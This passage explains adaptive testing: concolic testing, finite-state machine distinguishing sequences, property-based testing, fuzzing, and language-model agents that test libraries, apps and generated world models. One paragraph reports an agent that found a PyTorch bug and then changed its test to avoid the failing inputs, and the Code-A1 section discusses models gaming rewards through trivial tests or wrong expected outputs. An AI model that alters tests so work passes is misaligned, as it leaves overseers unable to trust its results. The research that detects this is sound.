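An adaptive tester finds more errors than a fixed list when the results of earlier tests help it choose what to try next. In principle, it can always find at least as many, because it could ignore the results and work through the same list.

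### Solving for the right input

Some code runs only when an input has one exact value. Suppose a program crashes only when x, a 32-bit whole number, is 10. There are 2^32 possible values, so a random one has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of causing the crash. But a tester that can read the condition "x equals 10" can choose 10.

Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen (2005), in *DART*, automated this idea. Their tool runs a program on real inputs and also keeps track of each value as a formula, as symbolic execution does. The combination is now called concolic testing, from "concrete" and "symbolic". This function is a Python version of one of their examples:

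```
def check(x, y):
    if x != y:
        if 2 * x == x + 10:
            raise Exception("error")
```

On the first run, DART picked 269,167,349 for x and 889,801,541 for y. The two numbers differ, so the program reached the second condition, which was false. DART recorded the path as "x ≠ y and 2x ≠ x + 10". It then reversed the last part and used a solver to find numbers for which x ≠ y and 2x = x + 10. The solver returned x = 10, and the second run reached the error.

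If a formula is too hard for the solver, such as one that multiplies two unknown numbers, DART uses the actual value from the run instead. This lets it continue testing, though it may miss some paths. Each error it reports comes with an input that causes it. In oSIP, a library for setting up internet calls, DART found ways to crash 65% of about 600 functions.

A program can still have too many paths to explore. Thirty independent yes-or-no decisions in a row give over a billion paths. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 178 publications, describes this as the main obstacle to using symbolic execution on larger programs. DART also detects only crashes, programs that never stop, and violations of conditions that a programmer has written into the code. The earlier function that returned n // 2 instead of the largest divisor would pass,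 because it has no branches and never crashes.

### Working out a hidden state

Many programs remember things that a tester can't see directly. A finite-state machine is a simple model of such a program. It has a fixed set of states, and each input produces an output and may move the machine to another state. This example comes from Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*:

| State | Input a | Input b |
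|---|---|---|
| 1 | outputs 0, stays in 1 | outputs 1, moves to 2 |
| 2 | outputs 1, stays in 2 | outputs 1, moves to 3 |
| 3 | outputs 0, stays in 3 | outputs 0, moves to 1 |

Suppose we know this table but not which state the machine started in. We can identify the starting state by applying the inputs a, b, because the outputs are 0, 1 from state 1, 1, 1 from state 2, and 0, 0 from state 3. These inputs form a preset distinguishing sequence, which is a fixed list of inputs that gives a different result for every starting state. An adaptive version also begins with a, but it can stop if the output is 1, since only state 2 gives that result.

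Here adapting saves at most one input. For other machines, no fixed list works at all:

| State | Input a | Input b | Input c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | outputs 0, stays in 1 | outputs 0, stays in 1 | outputs 0, stays in 1 |
| 2 | outputs 0, stays in 2 | outputs 1, stays in 2 | outputs 0, moves to 1 |
| 3 | outputs 1, stays in 3 | outputs 0, stays in 3 | outputs 0, stays in 3 |
| 4 | outputs 1, stays in 4 | outputs 0, moves to 3 | outputs 1, stays in 4 |

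Only b can separate state 1 from state 2, and only c can separate state 3 from state 4. But if the machine started in state 3 or 4, b outputs 0 and leaves it in state 3, so no later input can reveal where it started. Input c likewise makes states 1 and 2 indistinguishable. A fixed list needs both b and c, but whichever comes first prevents the other from separating its pair of states. An adaptive test takes two inputs. It starts with a, then uses b if the output was 0 and c if it was 1.

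*Testing finite-state machines* (Lee and Yannakakis, 1994) shows that deciding whether a machine has a preset distinguishing sequence is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method and most experts doubt that one exists. For some machines, even the shortest preset sequence is exponentially long. The paper gives an efficient method for adaptive sequences. According to *Incomplete Distinguishing Sequences for Finite State Machines* (Hierons and Türker), this method needs at most n(n − 1)/2 inputs in a row for a machine with n states, or 4,950 for 100 states. Some machines have no distinguishing sequence of either kind.

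### What no finite test can prove

These results assume that the machine matches its table. Testing whether a generated program matches its design is harder. Lee and Yannakakis point out that for any test, some faulty machine would give correct outputs throughout the test and fail later. For example, a game with a move counter could follow the rules for 1,000 moves and break them on the next. Without a limit on the number of states, no finite test, fixed or adaptive, can prove that a program is correct.

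Even with a limit, the test may be too long to run. Yannakakis gives the example of a combination lock in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*. With d possible inputs and n states, a tester may have to try all d^(n−1) combinations, or a million for a lock with a six-digit code. Adapting the test doesn't help, because a wrong code gives no clue to the right one. If a program might have k more states than its design, the test has to be about d^k times as long. With ten possible inputs, allowing for three extra states makes the test about 1,000 times as long.

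A related problem is that random inputs can keep a machine in one region for a very long time if few inputs lead out of it. In Beacon, for example, random players almost never reached the final round. Lee and Yannakakis describe a partial remedy, which is to record what the test has covered and give priority to other inputs.

### Property-based testing and shrinking

Property-based testing replaces a list of expected outputs with a rule that should hold for every valid input. A programmer writes the rule and describes the valid inputs. A tool such as Hypothesis, for Python, then generates inputs (100 by default) and checks the rule on each.

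For the function that returned n // 2, one rule is that the result must divide n evenly. Every odd number from 5 upwards breaks this rule, so random inputs would expose the mistake almost at once. If the first failure is 8,371, Hypothesis tries simpler numbers to find a failure that is much easier to understand, and may end with 5, for which the function returns 2. In this basic form, only this shrinking is adaptive, because the tool picks its first inputs without using earlier results.

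The method also works on sequences of actions. In the robot domain, a tool can choose any action the domain permits in the current state, apply it, and check the earlier invariant that the hand is either free or holding exactly one box. The permitted actions depend on the actions taken so far, so this test is adaptive throughout.

Fault B, where dropping a box doesn't free the hand, might first appear in a run where the robot moves to L2 and back, picks up a box, moves to L2 and drops it. The tool then removes actions as long as the failure still occurs, which leaves "pick, drop". After those two actions, the robot holds nothing but its hand isn't free. Checking the invariant detects this fault with one box, whereas a planner needed two.

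Fault C lets the robot pick up a box when its hand is full, and the failing action sequence shrinks to "pick, pick". The correct domain doesn't allow the second action, but the faulty one does, which leaves the robot holding two boxes. The test can catch errors that recordings and planners miss, because it tries actions the model permits and then checks the result against a rule from outside the model.

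### Coverage, mutants and comparisons

A coverage-guided fuzzer makes small changes to existing inputs and keeps any new input that reaches code no earlier input reached. Suppose a program checks a four-byte password one byte at a time. Guessing all four bytes at once takes about 4.3 billion tries on average. But each correct byte lets the program run a little further, so the fuzzer can keep that byte and work on the next. If each try changes one randomly chosen byte, the fuzzer needs about 4,000 tries on average. If the program compares all four bytes in a single step, a partly correct password runs the same lines as a wrong one, so coverage can't guide the fuzzer, though concolic testing would still find the password.

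Mutation testing measures whether the tests would detect a mistake, while coverage shows only that the code ran. A tool makes copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small deliberate change, and runs the tests on each copy. For example, removing the free-hand condition from the correct robot domain produces fault C. If the tests only ever deliver one box, they all still pass and the mutant "survives", which shows that the tests need a case like "pick, pick". Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original, so no test could catch them. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, describes a system at Meta that gives surviving mutants to a language model, which writes tests to catch them. This caught a larger share of mutants than using coverage as a guide had.

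Differential testing runs two programs, or two parts of one program, that should agree, and checks whether they do. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PostgreSQL, a widely used database. One PostgreSQL function returns the nth value in a range of rows, and another returns a list of all the values in that range. An AI agent wrote a test that ran both functions on random tables and checked whether they agreed. On one small table with tied rows, the first function returned nothing even though the second function's list contained a value.

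As with PatchDiff, a difference doesn't always show which side is wrong.

### Property-based tests in a repair loop

*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses two language-model agents, a generator that writes a program and a tester that looks for mistakes in it. The tester proposes five properties from the task description, drops any that contradict the examples in the task, and writes 64 inputs. If the program breaks a property, the generator receives the property, the shortest failing input and the program's output, and can revise the program up to five times.

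On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 63.1% in a single attempt and 75.5% with PGS. Self-Debug, an earlier method with the same limit of five revisions, reached 72.8%. On the harder CodeContests problems, the model solved 42.1% in a single attempt, 55.9% with PGS and 49.9% with Self-Debug. More than half of the gain therefore came from feedback and further attempts, and the rest came from properties.

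The form of the feedback also mattered. In one trial on difficult LiveCodeBench problems, models revised programs that had failed an example test. Showing them the input with the expected and actual outputs raised the success rate from 28.1% to 32.0%. Describing the same failure as a broken property raised it to 36.2%. Shrinking the failing input also helped. On easy LiveCodeBench problems, feedback with the shortest failing input raised the average success rate by 13.2 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for the longest. The difference was much smaller on SWE-bench, at 3.7 points compared with 3.2.

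A tester can catch a generator's mistakes even when both use the same language model, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. For example, someone who can't write a sorting program can still easily recognise a sorted list. On 100 LiveCodeBench problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 63% but was right 87% of the time when it checked solutions. Qwen2.5, a weaker model, tested DeepSeek's programs nearly as well as DeepSeek did.

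Before any repairs, 25.3% of outcomes were wrong answers. Adding the property checks turned about half of these into visible errors but missed the other half, because the program satisfied every property the tester had written.

### Agents that test real libraries

Maaz and colleagues ran their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent read each module's code and documentation, wrote tests for properties the code was supposed to have, and ran them in Hypothesis. When a test failed, the agent checked whether the test itself was wrong and, if so, revised it and ran it again.

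This produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50, chosen at random from the 80% that a language model had ranked highest. They judged 56% of the 50 to be real bugs and 32% to be both real and worth reporting. One real bug was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. A function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative ones because of rounding errors. The maintainers accepted a fix.

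Maaz and colleagues estimate the cost at about $10 per real bug. They apply the 56% rate to all the reports, but the sample left out the lowest-ranked fifth, so the cost in this run was probably somewhat higher.

Most of the false alarms are mistakes about what a program is meant to do. For example, the agent reported that a class called LookupDict didn't behave like an ordinary Python dictionary, despite its name, but a maintainer had explained three years earlier that it wasn't meant to.

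Naziri and colleagues tried the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten large programs, including compilers and databases. They compared it with Proptest-AI, a system that writes property-based tests from documentation but never runs them. Two researchers examined 30 failures from each system and found that nine of the agent's were real errors, as were four of Proptest-AI's. The samples are too small to confirm that these rates differ. Proptest-AI also produced about twice as many distinct failures, so the two systems may have found similar numbers of real errors, roughly 190 for the agent and 170 for Proptest-AI. Running and revising the tests seems to have removed false alarms more than it uncovered new bugs.

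In a longer search, Naziri and colleagues used a language model to filter the agent's failures, then read the remaining candidates themselves and reported 180 bugs. Developers had confirmed 109, rejected three and not yet responded to the others. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and other people had independently reported the rest. Of the 180 reported bugs, 24 were crashes or hangs and the others were wrong results, which a fuzzer that looks for crashes would miss.

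Fuzzers were better than the agent's tests at finding crashes, which is what they are built to do. In 12 hours on two compilers, a fuzzer called MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent's tests found four, with none in common. The agent's tests covered only 30 features of each compiler, while MetaMut could test the whole compiler.

As with the machines above, one of the agent's tests had to work out a hidden state, this time in cronie, a Linux program that runs jobs at set times. Each line of cronie's input file is either a setting or a job, but cronie doesn't report how it has read a line. It rejects any file with more than 1,000 settings, so the test wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line in question. If cronie gave an error, it had read that line as a setting.

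In another case, the agent found and reported a failure in a PyTorch function, then changed its test so that it no longer generated the inputs that caused the failure. The reporting step matters here because the final test alone would pass with the bug still there.

Both studies tested established software, most of it written by people. They show that agents can find errors that ordinary testing has missed, but don't give a detection rate for newly generated programs.

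### Training a tester against a coder

A language model can also learn to write tests that expose errors. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two models, a coder and a tester, against each other. The coder received more reward when its programs passed tests. The tester read each program and received more reward for valid tests that the program failed.

A single model that wrote both the code and the tests could make the tests trivial and earn an easy reward for passing them. Using separate models removes that incentive. The tester could also have gained by stating wrong expected outputs, so the system checked each one against a reference solution and corrected any errors. It also saved the tests that the coder had failed and reused them later, which is the retesting step of the loop.

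The trained coders matched or outperformed models trained on human-written tests. The trained tester with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored 15.29 for test generation, compared with 14.72 for an untrained model with 7 billion. *RM -RF* (2026) reports that a similar system, UTRL, trained a small tester that outperformed GPT-4.1 at writing tests.

Reference solutions are often unavailable, so other projects try to train testers without them. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the coder's own correct and incorrect programs to train the tester. In *ACE* (2026), the model writes only test inputs, and the training signal comes from how candidate programs behave when they run. As the tester improves, *ATGen* (2025) makes its job harder by generating faulty programs that pass its current tests. These projects mostly use small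 models and short programming problems, so it isn't clear how much such training would improve a leading model of late 2026.

### When an agent's own tests made no difference

Writing and running more tests doesn't always improve programs. In their survey, Chu and colleagues found that feedback from compilers and test runs helps language models write tests that run. The effect of this feedback on whether the tests have the right expected outputs, or detect faults, varies from study to study.

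*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks in which agents could write tests whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 created new test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% of its attempts and solved 63.4%. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't show what the tests contributed.

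In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed the instructions for four models to encourage or discourage writing new test files, then compared the results with the same models' earlier attempts. The agents started or stopped writing tests as instructed on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks, depending on the model. The number of tasks solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The amount of computation changed substantially for three of the models.

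The agents' test files may have done little checking. They contained more print statements than assertions, so the agents seem to have used them largely to see what the code was doing. An agent that writes no test file can get the same information by running the code or the project's existing tests. Tests that do check results may repeat the agent's misunderstanding of the issue, as probably happened when GPT-4o wrote tests for the car platform.

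SWE-bench scores could also understate the benefit of an agent's tests. If those tests lead the agent to fix an error that the benchmark's tests don't detect, the agent's score stays the same.

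## How is a program tested by using it?

In simulation-based testing, a tester uses the whole program as a person would, taking an action, looking at the result and choosing the next action. A person, a set of rules or a language model then examines the trajectory of actions and results for errors. This can find errors like those in the endless runner's car platform, which unit tests missed.

The tester can be a script, a planner or a language-model agent. A script follows a simple rule, such as trying every action the program offers. It is fast but has no particular goal.

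A planner can find steps towards a goal, given a trusted PDDL model of the program. If a plan works in the model but fails in the program, the two disagree. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, studied whether video game testers could use a planner without learning PDDL. The testers wrote goals in informal language, and six language models translated them. Every language model translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%.

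A language-model agent doesn't need a PDDL model. It can read the instructions and look at the screen, but it can also misunderstand them.

### A check for each kind of error

The table shows how six checks would do on the two faulty robot domains. In fault B, dropping a box never frees the hand. In fault C, the robot can pick up a box even when its hand is full.

| Error | What the tester does | Fault B | Fault C |
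|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent state update | Counts the boxes after every action | Missed | Missed |
| Inconsistent state update | Picks up a box, puts it back and compares the state with the start | Caught | Missed |
| Inconsistent state update | Restarts and compares the new start with the old one | Missed | Missed |
| Missing precondition | Tries to pick up a box with a full hand | Missed | Caught |
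| Unreachable goal | Tries to deliver both boxes, then searches every reachable state | Caught | Missed |
| Nondeterminism | Repeats the same actions from the same start | Missed | Missed |

Counting the boxes is a conservation check, which tests whether a quantity that should stay the same has changed. Such a check would catch a game that puts an apple in the player's bag but leaves a copy on the tree, because the number of apples goes up. It misses both robot faults because neither creates or destroys a box.

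A round-trip check performs an action, undoes it and compares the result with the starting state. The check catches fault B because the robot's hand is no longer free after it picks up a box and puts it back. Even a longer round trip misses fault C, because the robot can pick up both boxes, drop both and return exactly to the starting state.

A reset check restarts the program after some use. It catches programs that carry something over from one game to the next, such as a score that doesn't go back to zero.

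To find a missing precondition, the tester has to try actions that the program should refuse, such as picking up a second box. Many programs list the actions available at each moment. A tester that tries only the listed actions can find fault C, because the list includes the forbidden action. But it can't find the opposite error, where the list omits an action that should be possible, so it needs to try unlisted actions too.

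The natural way to test for an unreachable goal is to attempt the task. With fault B and two boxes, the tester delivers box 1 and returns to L1, but the program doesn't allow it to pick up box 2. This failure suggests that the fault is in the drop action, whereas a planner would report only that no plan exists.

One failed attempt doesn't prove that the goal is unreachable, since another route might work. If the problem is small, an exhaustive search can settle whether the goal is reachable. The correct domain has 16 reachable states with two boxes but about 23 million with 20, so searching a small version first makes sense. That version still needs at least two boxes to reveal fault B.

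Replaying the same actions from the same start reveals nondeterminism, where identical inputs give different results. Some programs are random on purpose, so each replay should also use the same seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. If the results still differ, other failures become hard to reproduce and repair.

### Simulations that complete with the wrong settings

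A program can pass a conservation check while solving the wrong problem. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, November 2026) describes this in simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. Language models prepared input files for GEOS, an established simulator. One request was to inject 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then stop and monitor the site until day 3,650.

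The generated files set the injection rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and didn't stop the injection when they should have. If the injection continued to the end, the simulations stored about 6 or 12 times as much carbon dioxide as requested. They still ran to completion and passed the mass-balance check, because the increase in stored carbon dioxide matched the amount injected. To catch these errors, a check has to compare the injection rate and dates with the request.

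Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given documentation and examples and wrote 20 input files for two simpler problems. All 20 had a valid structure, but none led to an acceptable simulation. All 20 attempts succeeded in a version of the system where ordinary code corrected the files' structure and calculated the starting conditions and well settings.

Taverniers and colleagues also put seven defects into another simulation and turned off the checks on its inputs. Five stopped the simulation or failed a physics check, but two passed. One gave solid rock a negative density, which an input check would normally reject. The other made the sealing layer above the storage zone as permeable as the zone itself. That value is reasonable for some rocks, so a check can catch this defect only if it specifies which layer is meant to be the seal.

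### Playing generated text games

The ByteSized32 study had GPT-4 write 96 text games about everyday tasks and tested them with both a script and a language-model agent. From the start of a game and from each new state, the script reads the list of valid actions and tries up to 100 for each verb. Wang and colleagues usually limited this search to three moves because a game can offer as many as 2,000 actions at a time. Their 32 example games take an average of 12.8 moves to win, so a three-move search can find crashes near the start but rarely reaches an ending.

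The short sequences also help find actions that make no physical sense, such as taking food from a closed fridge. The researchers picked 100 sequences from each game, spread evenly over the verbs, and asked GPT-4 whether each was realistic. On 200 sequences, its answers agreed closely with those of two people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 means that two judges always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict).

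Finding out whether a game can be won was much harder. A GPT-4 agent played each game, and could say "done" if it thought it had finished or "bug" if it thought the task was impossible. The 96 games ended as follows:

- The agent reached the end of 17 games.
- In 16, it said "done" but the game didn't register an ending.
- In 34, it said "bug".
- The other 29 crashed while it was playing.

Some of the reported bugs were real. In one game, the player had to buy a snack with the coins in the room. The agent collected every coin and put all 41 cents into the vending machine, but the cheapest snack it tried cost a dollar.

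However, a person who played the same games won 36 of them (37.5%), while the agent won 17.8%. The agent therefore missed at least 19 winnable games. Kappa was only 0.43. Judging whether three moves are realistic takes some common sense, but winning a game requires finding a long series of correct moves. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was too weak a player and used the person's results instead. A stronger model would probably come closer to the human results.

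### Clicking through websites and apps

Websites and apps are harder to test with a script, because two programs that meet the same request can have different buttons in different places. To deal with this, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an agent called AppEvalPilot in *You Don't Know Until You Click*. It reads the description of an app and writes about 15 to 20 test cases. It then carries them out with a mouse and keyboard, using screenshots and a text description of the screen to decide what to do next. It marks each case as a pass, a fail or uncertain.

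The agent, AppEvalPilot, is part of RealDevWorld, a system for evaluating generated software that also includes RealDevBench, a set of 194 programming tasks. About half of the tasks involve displaying content, and 17% are games. The researchers tried AppEvalPilot on 49 apps made with Lovable, a commercial AI app builder. Three professional testers worked through the same test cases, and the agent's verdicts matched theirs 92% of the time. The testers also scored each feature separately, and their scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the agent's (the maximum is 1). Browser-Use, a general web agent, matched the testers' verdicts on 76% of test cases, and its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with theirs.

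Using the apps also gave different results from reading their code. In a comparison of several app builders, a language model that read the code scored Bolt's apps higher on average than Lovable's (0.69 to 0.58), but AppEvalPilot, which used the apps, put Lovable ahead (0.74 to 0.54). On the 49 apps that people had tested, the scores from reading code were 2.8 times as far from the human scores as AppEvalPilot's were.

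WebGen-Bench, another 2025 benchmark, has 101 website descriptions and 647 test cases. Each test case fixes the task in advance, but an agent chooses the clicks. A "yes" counts as one point and a "partial" as half a point. In results from *WebViSE* (2026), websites by Claude Opus 5 got 245 "yes" verdicts, 245 "partial" and 157 "no", so

score = (245 + 0.5 × 245) / 647 = 56.8%.

A site where half the features work fully and a site where every feature works only partly could get the same score, so the separate counts are more useful for repairs.

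Other systems use an agent while they build. *WebGen-Agent* (2025) describes a system that returns an agent's findings to the language model writing the site. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) reports a WebGen-Bench score of 85.6% for a system that tests and repairs each site during construction. Each site started from a picture of its homepage as well as a description, so the score isn't directly comparable with Claude Opus 5's. In *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026), the model building a site can choose when to ask a simulated user a question, write code, test the site on screen or submit it. The users' requests contain deliberate traps.

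Newer benchmarks also give the tester more freedom. *WebCraftBench* (2026) describes Cookie-Bench, in which the agent has no checklist and plans its tests from the user's request. WebCraftBench itself hides the acceptance criteria from the agent that explores the app. It uses code coverage to guide the agent towards features it hasn't tried.

### Is the program broken or is the tester weak?

When an agent can't complete a task, the program may be broken or the agent may have missed a button. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DiagEval*, explain why a successful run is more informative than a failed one. A feature works if at least one route through the program leads to the right result, so one successful run is enough to show that it works, but a failed run rules out only the route the agent took.

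In a later trial, AppEvalPilot used Gemini 3 Flash to judge 429 test cases from RealDevBench whose correct verdicts were known. It was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 92% in the earlier trial. Using Claude Opus 4.6 instead raised this only to 69.9%, so a weak model doesn't explain the whole difference. The earlier trial covered apps from a single builder, and those apps may have been easier to test.

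Most of the mistakes were false alarms. Hong and colleagues then added DiagEval, a method for investigating each failure before accepting it. The table gives the results on RealDevBench and on WebDevJudge-Unit, a set of 502 tests of web features.

| Test set | Method | "Fail" verdicts | Wrong | "Pass" verdicts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealDevBench | AppEvalPilot alone | 205 | 132 (64%) | 224 | 18 (8%) |
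| RealDevBench | With DiagEval | 112 | 50 (45%) | 317 | 29 (9%) |
| WebDevJudge-Unit | AppEvalPilot alone | 300 | 114 (38%) | 202 | 37 (18%) |
| WebDevJudge-Unit | With DiagEval | 206 | 46 (22%) | 296 | 63 (21%) |

On RealDevBench, nearly two thirds of the agent's "fail" verdicts were wrong, compared with 8% of its "pass" verdicts. A pass can be wrong because an agent may wrongly judge that it has succeeded.

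After a failure, DiagEval has a second language model read the record of the run, choose a step to restart from and suggest what went wrong. The agent then tries up to three probes in each of two rounds. A probe can do the same thing in another way, look for hidden parts of the screen or repeat the action to see whether it fails again. In one test, the agent had to upvote a post in a particular forum. It failed on the site's homepage, and trying again failed in the same way. The agent found the button with a probe that looked for parts of the site it hadn't seen, and the vote count rose from 1,500 to 1,501.

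A successful probe ends the investigation with a pass. After a failed one, DiagEval updates a score p, which represents how likely the program is to be broken:

new p = p / (p + (1 − p) × γ).

Here γ is how likely the probe would be to fail even if the program worked. It is 0.6 for trying another way, 0.5 for looking elsewhere and 0.4 for repeating the action. The score p starts at 0.5, and DiagEval reports a fault once it reaches 0.7. If another way of doing the task fails, p rises to 0.625, and a second such failure raises it to 0.74. A single failed repeat raises p from 0.5 to 0.71, which is enough to report a fault. Hong and colleagues chose these numbers by hand and warn that p isn't a true probability.

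DiagEval raised overall accuracy to 81.6% on RealDevBench and 78.3% on WebDevJudge-Unit. It corrected 62% of the false alarms on the first benchmark and 60% on the second, while rerunning the whole test up to twice corrected only 46% and 28%. However, DiagEval also accepted 11 broken features on RealDevBench and 26 on WebDevJudge-Unit that AppEvalPilot had correctly rejected.

### Correcting planning models through use

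A generated planning model is easier to correct if the real environment, or a trusted simulator of it, is available. In *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning*, Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues (2024) first measured how often a planner alone reveals an error. They removed one random precondition or effect at a time from 15 correct domains. On average, the planner failed to find a plan in only 14% of cases, so it did not reveal the error in the other 86%.

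They addressed this with exploration walks, which are random sequences of actions that can be executed in either the model or the environment. The system tries each walk in the other and measures how often the walks run. This only requires checking whether an action can be executed in the environment, so nobody has to supply a correct PDDL file.

Exploration walks can find both robot faults. A walk from the model with fault C might be "pick up box 1, pick up box 2", and the second action would fail on the real robot. A walk from the real robot might be "pick up box 1, drop it, pick up box 1", and the last action would fail in the model with fault B. If every available action is equally likely, two in nine walks of two actions reveal fault C, and two in nine walks of three actions reveal fault B. Like random games, random walks are less useful for finding errors that appear only after many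 correct moves.

Mahdavi and colleagues used the results to choose among GPT-4's drafts and guide its corrections. Across ten domains, the final models solved 66% of tasks, compared with 34% for models that GPT-4 wrote in one attempt.

Refusals are more useful when they come with a reason. *Language Models Can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback* (Zhu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes PSALM, which starts with only the names of the actions and predicates. It tries plans, and each refusal identifies a precondition that the plan didn't meet. PSALM learned every precondition and effect in seven domains.

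An action may be refused because the problem file puts an object in the wrong place, even when the action's rules are correct. *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to visual environments. After each failure, a language model checked the problem file first. Without this check, learning took 287 actions instead of 158 in a simulated home, and 928 instead of 135 in a simple fighting game.

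*Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of error. A solver error occurs when the planner can't produce a plan, perhaps because of a syntax mistake or an impossible goal. A simulation error occurs when an action in the plan fails in the environment, such as walking through a closed door. The paper's system, PDDLego+, corrects solver errors first, since it can't test a plan until one exists. If an action then fails, the system goes back to the state before the plan and corrects the planner's input files again. It allows up to five retries for each error.

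The researchers tested PDDLego+ on finding a coin in a set of rooms and on household tasks. Most errors in both were solver errors. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the system succeeded in 86% of the coin games and 38% of the household tasks. An earlier version, which made no repairs and stopped at the first error, succeeded in 49% and 3%.

A successful run can leave errors in the model undetected, because the run may not depend on the faulty rule. Gong and colleagues took ten domain files from successful coin games and found that seven had incomplete rules for opening doors or moving between rooms. When they used the files in new games, 20 of 30 attempts succeeded with the three complete files, compared with 28 of 70 with the others.

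## How much does adaptive testing improve generated world models?

Agent2World, the December 2025 system, tests generated world models with two language-model agents. One writes unit tests, and the other tries the model out in simulation. Hu and colleagues compared Agent2World with earlier systems on planning domains, simulators and text games. It scored higher on most measures, but testing accounts for only part of the improvement.

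### The four agents

Agent2World has four agents, which share one language model but have different instructions and tools. Each agent can take up to ten steps at a time, such as running a command and reading its output.

The researcher looks for gaps in the description and searches the web to fill them. One task was CliffWalking, a game in which the player crosses a 4-by-12 grid without stepping off a cliff. The researcher reported that the player loses 1 point for an ordinary step and 100 for a fall, and that after a fall the player returns to the start and the game continues.

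The developer writes the world model from the description and this report, and can run the code while working on it.

The unit tester reads the code and writes tests for it. In the CliffWalking example, its instructions are to test that the program starts, handles valid and invalid actions, returns the right kinds of values and gives the same result when a step is repeated with the same seed. It then reports the likely cause of any failure and suggests up to three small fixes.

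The simulation tester plays the program and looks for problems such as unreachable goals, missing preconditions and inconsistent state updates. In the CliffWalking example, it can run its playing tool only once per round.

Hu and colleagues say the method needs no recorded trajectories or human labels. But the simulation tester's instructions include the term "GT", which seems to mean ground truth, and the tester has to report whether the program's states and rewards match. If the tool compared programs with the real environment, the tester had help that might not be available in a new project.

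### The repair loop

1. The researcher writes its report.
2. The developer writes a program.
3. The unit tester writes and runs its tests, and the simulation tester plays the program.
4. If both testers are satisfied, the system stops and returns the program.
5. Otherwise the developer revises the program using both testers' reports, and the system goes back to step 3.

The limit is two rounds for planning domains and text games, and three for simulators. The testers guide repairs, but when the system reaches the limit, it returns the latest program even if that program has just failed.

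In each round, the unit tester receives the current code, the description and the researcher's report, but not the results of earlier rounds. Its tests adapt mainly to the code, as PatchDiff's did, though it can also respond to results within its ten steps.

### Results on three benchmarks

Hu and colleagues used three existing benchmarks:

- Text2World has 101 planning domains to write in PDDL. Executability is the share of files that parse and pass a validator. The mean F1 score measures how well the predicates, parameters, preconditions and effects match a reference file, and files that don't parse appear to count as zero.
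- The Code World Models Benchmark has the 18 environments that Dainese and colleagues used for GIF-MCTS, the system that checks simulators against recordings. Accuracy again covers single steps, and return is the planner's score on the same scale from 0 (random actions) to 1 (the true environment). The averages imply that six environments have discrete actions and 12 have continuous ones.
- ByteSized32 asks for text games about everyday tasks. It measures whether each game runs, contains what the description requires, can be won and follows common sense.

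The table gives the results with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. For Text2World, the earlier system uses a PDDL validator to guide repairs. For the simulators it is GIF-MCTS, and for ByteSized32 it is a prompt with one example game. The single agent can search the web and run code, but has no separate testers.

| Measure | One attempt | Earlier system | Single agent | Agent2World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
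| Planning domains: executability | 45.5% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 93.1% |
| Planning domains: mean F1 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 69.6 | 75.4 |
| Discrete simulators: accuracy | 0.732 | 0.914 | 0.790 | 0.917 |
| Discrete simulators: return | 0.453 | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.833 |
| Continuous simulators: accuracy | 0.304 | 0.275 | 0.192 | 0.358 |
| Continuous simulators: return | 0.167 | 0.181 | 0.242 | 0.305 |
| Text games: run without errors | 76.0% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 89.6% |
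| Text games: realistic action sequences | 7.4% | 17.5% | 19.2% | 47.7% |
| Text games: winnable | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 14.6% |

On planning domains, most of the gain in F1 came from getting more files to parse. If files that failed to parse count as zero, those that parsed averaged about 77 with validator-guided repair and 81 with Agent2World. The single agent's average was higher, at 88, perhaps because its files that parsed were for easier domains.

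One domain shows the kind of error a file can contain even when it parses. The task was to make sandwiches and serve them to children, some of whom can't eat gluten. In the earlier system's file, making a sandwich both removes and adds the fact that the sandwich doesn't exist yet. PDDL applies removals first, so the fact stays true and the same sandwich can be made twice. The file also doesn't allow gluten-free sandwiches to be served to children without an allergy. Agent2World's file has neither mistake, but we can't tell from the final file whether a tester caught them or the developer never made them.

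On discrete simulators, accuracy was almost the same as with GIF-MCTS, while average return rose from 0.684 to 0.833. Rare but important steps, such as endings, could explain the difference, but the average covers only six environments. If the planner went from random-level to perfect results in one of them, the average would rise by 0.17, more than the difference observed.

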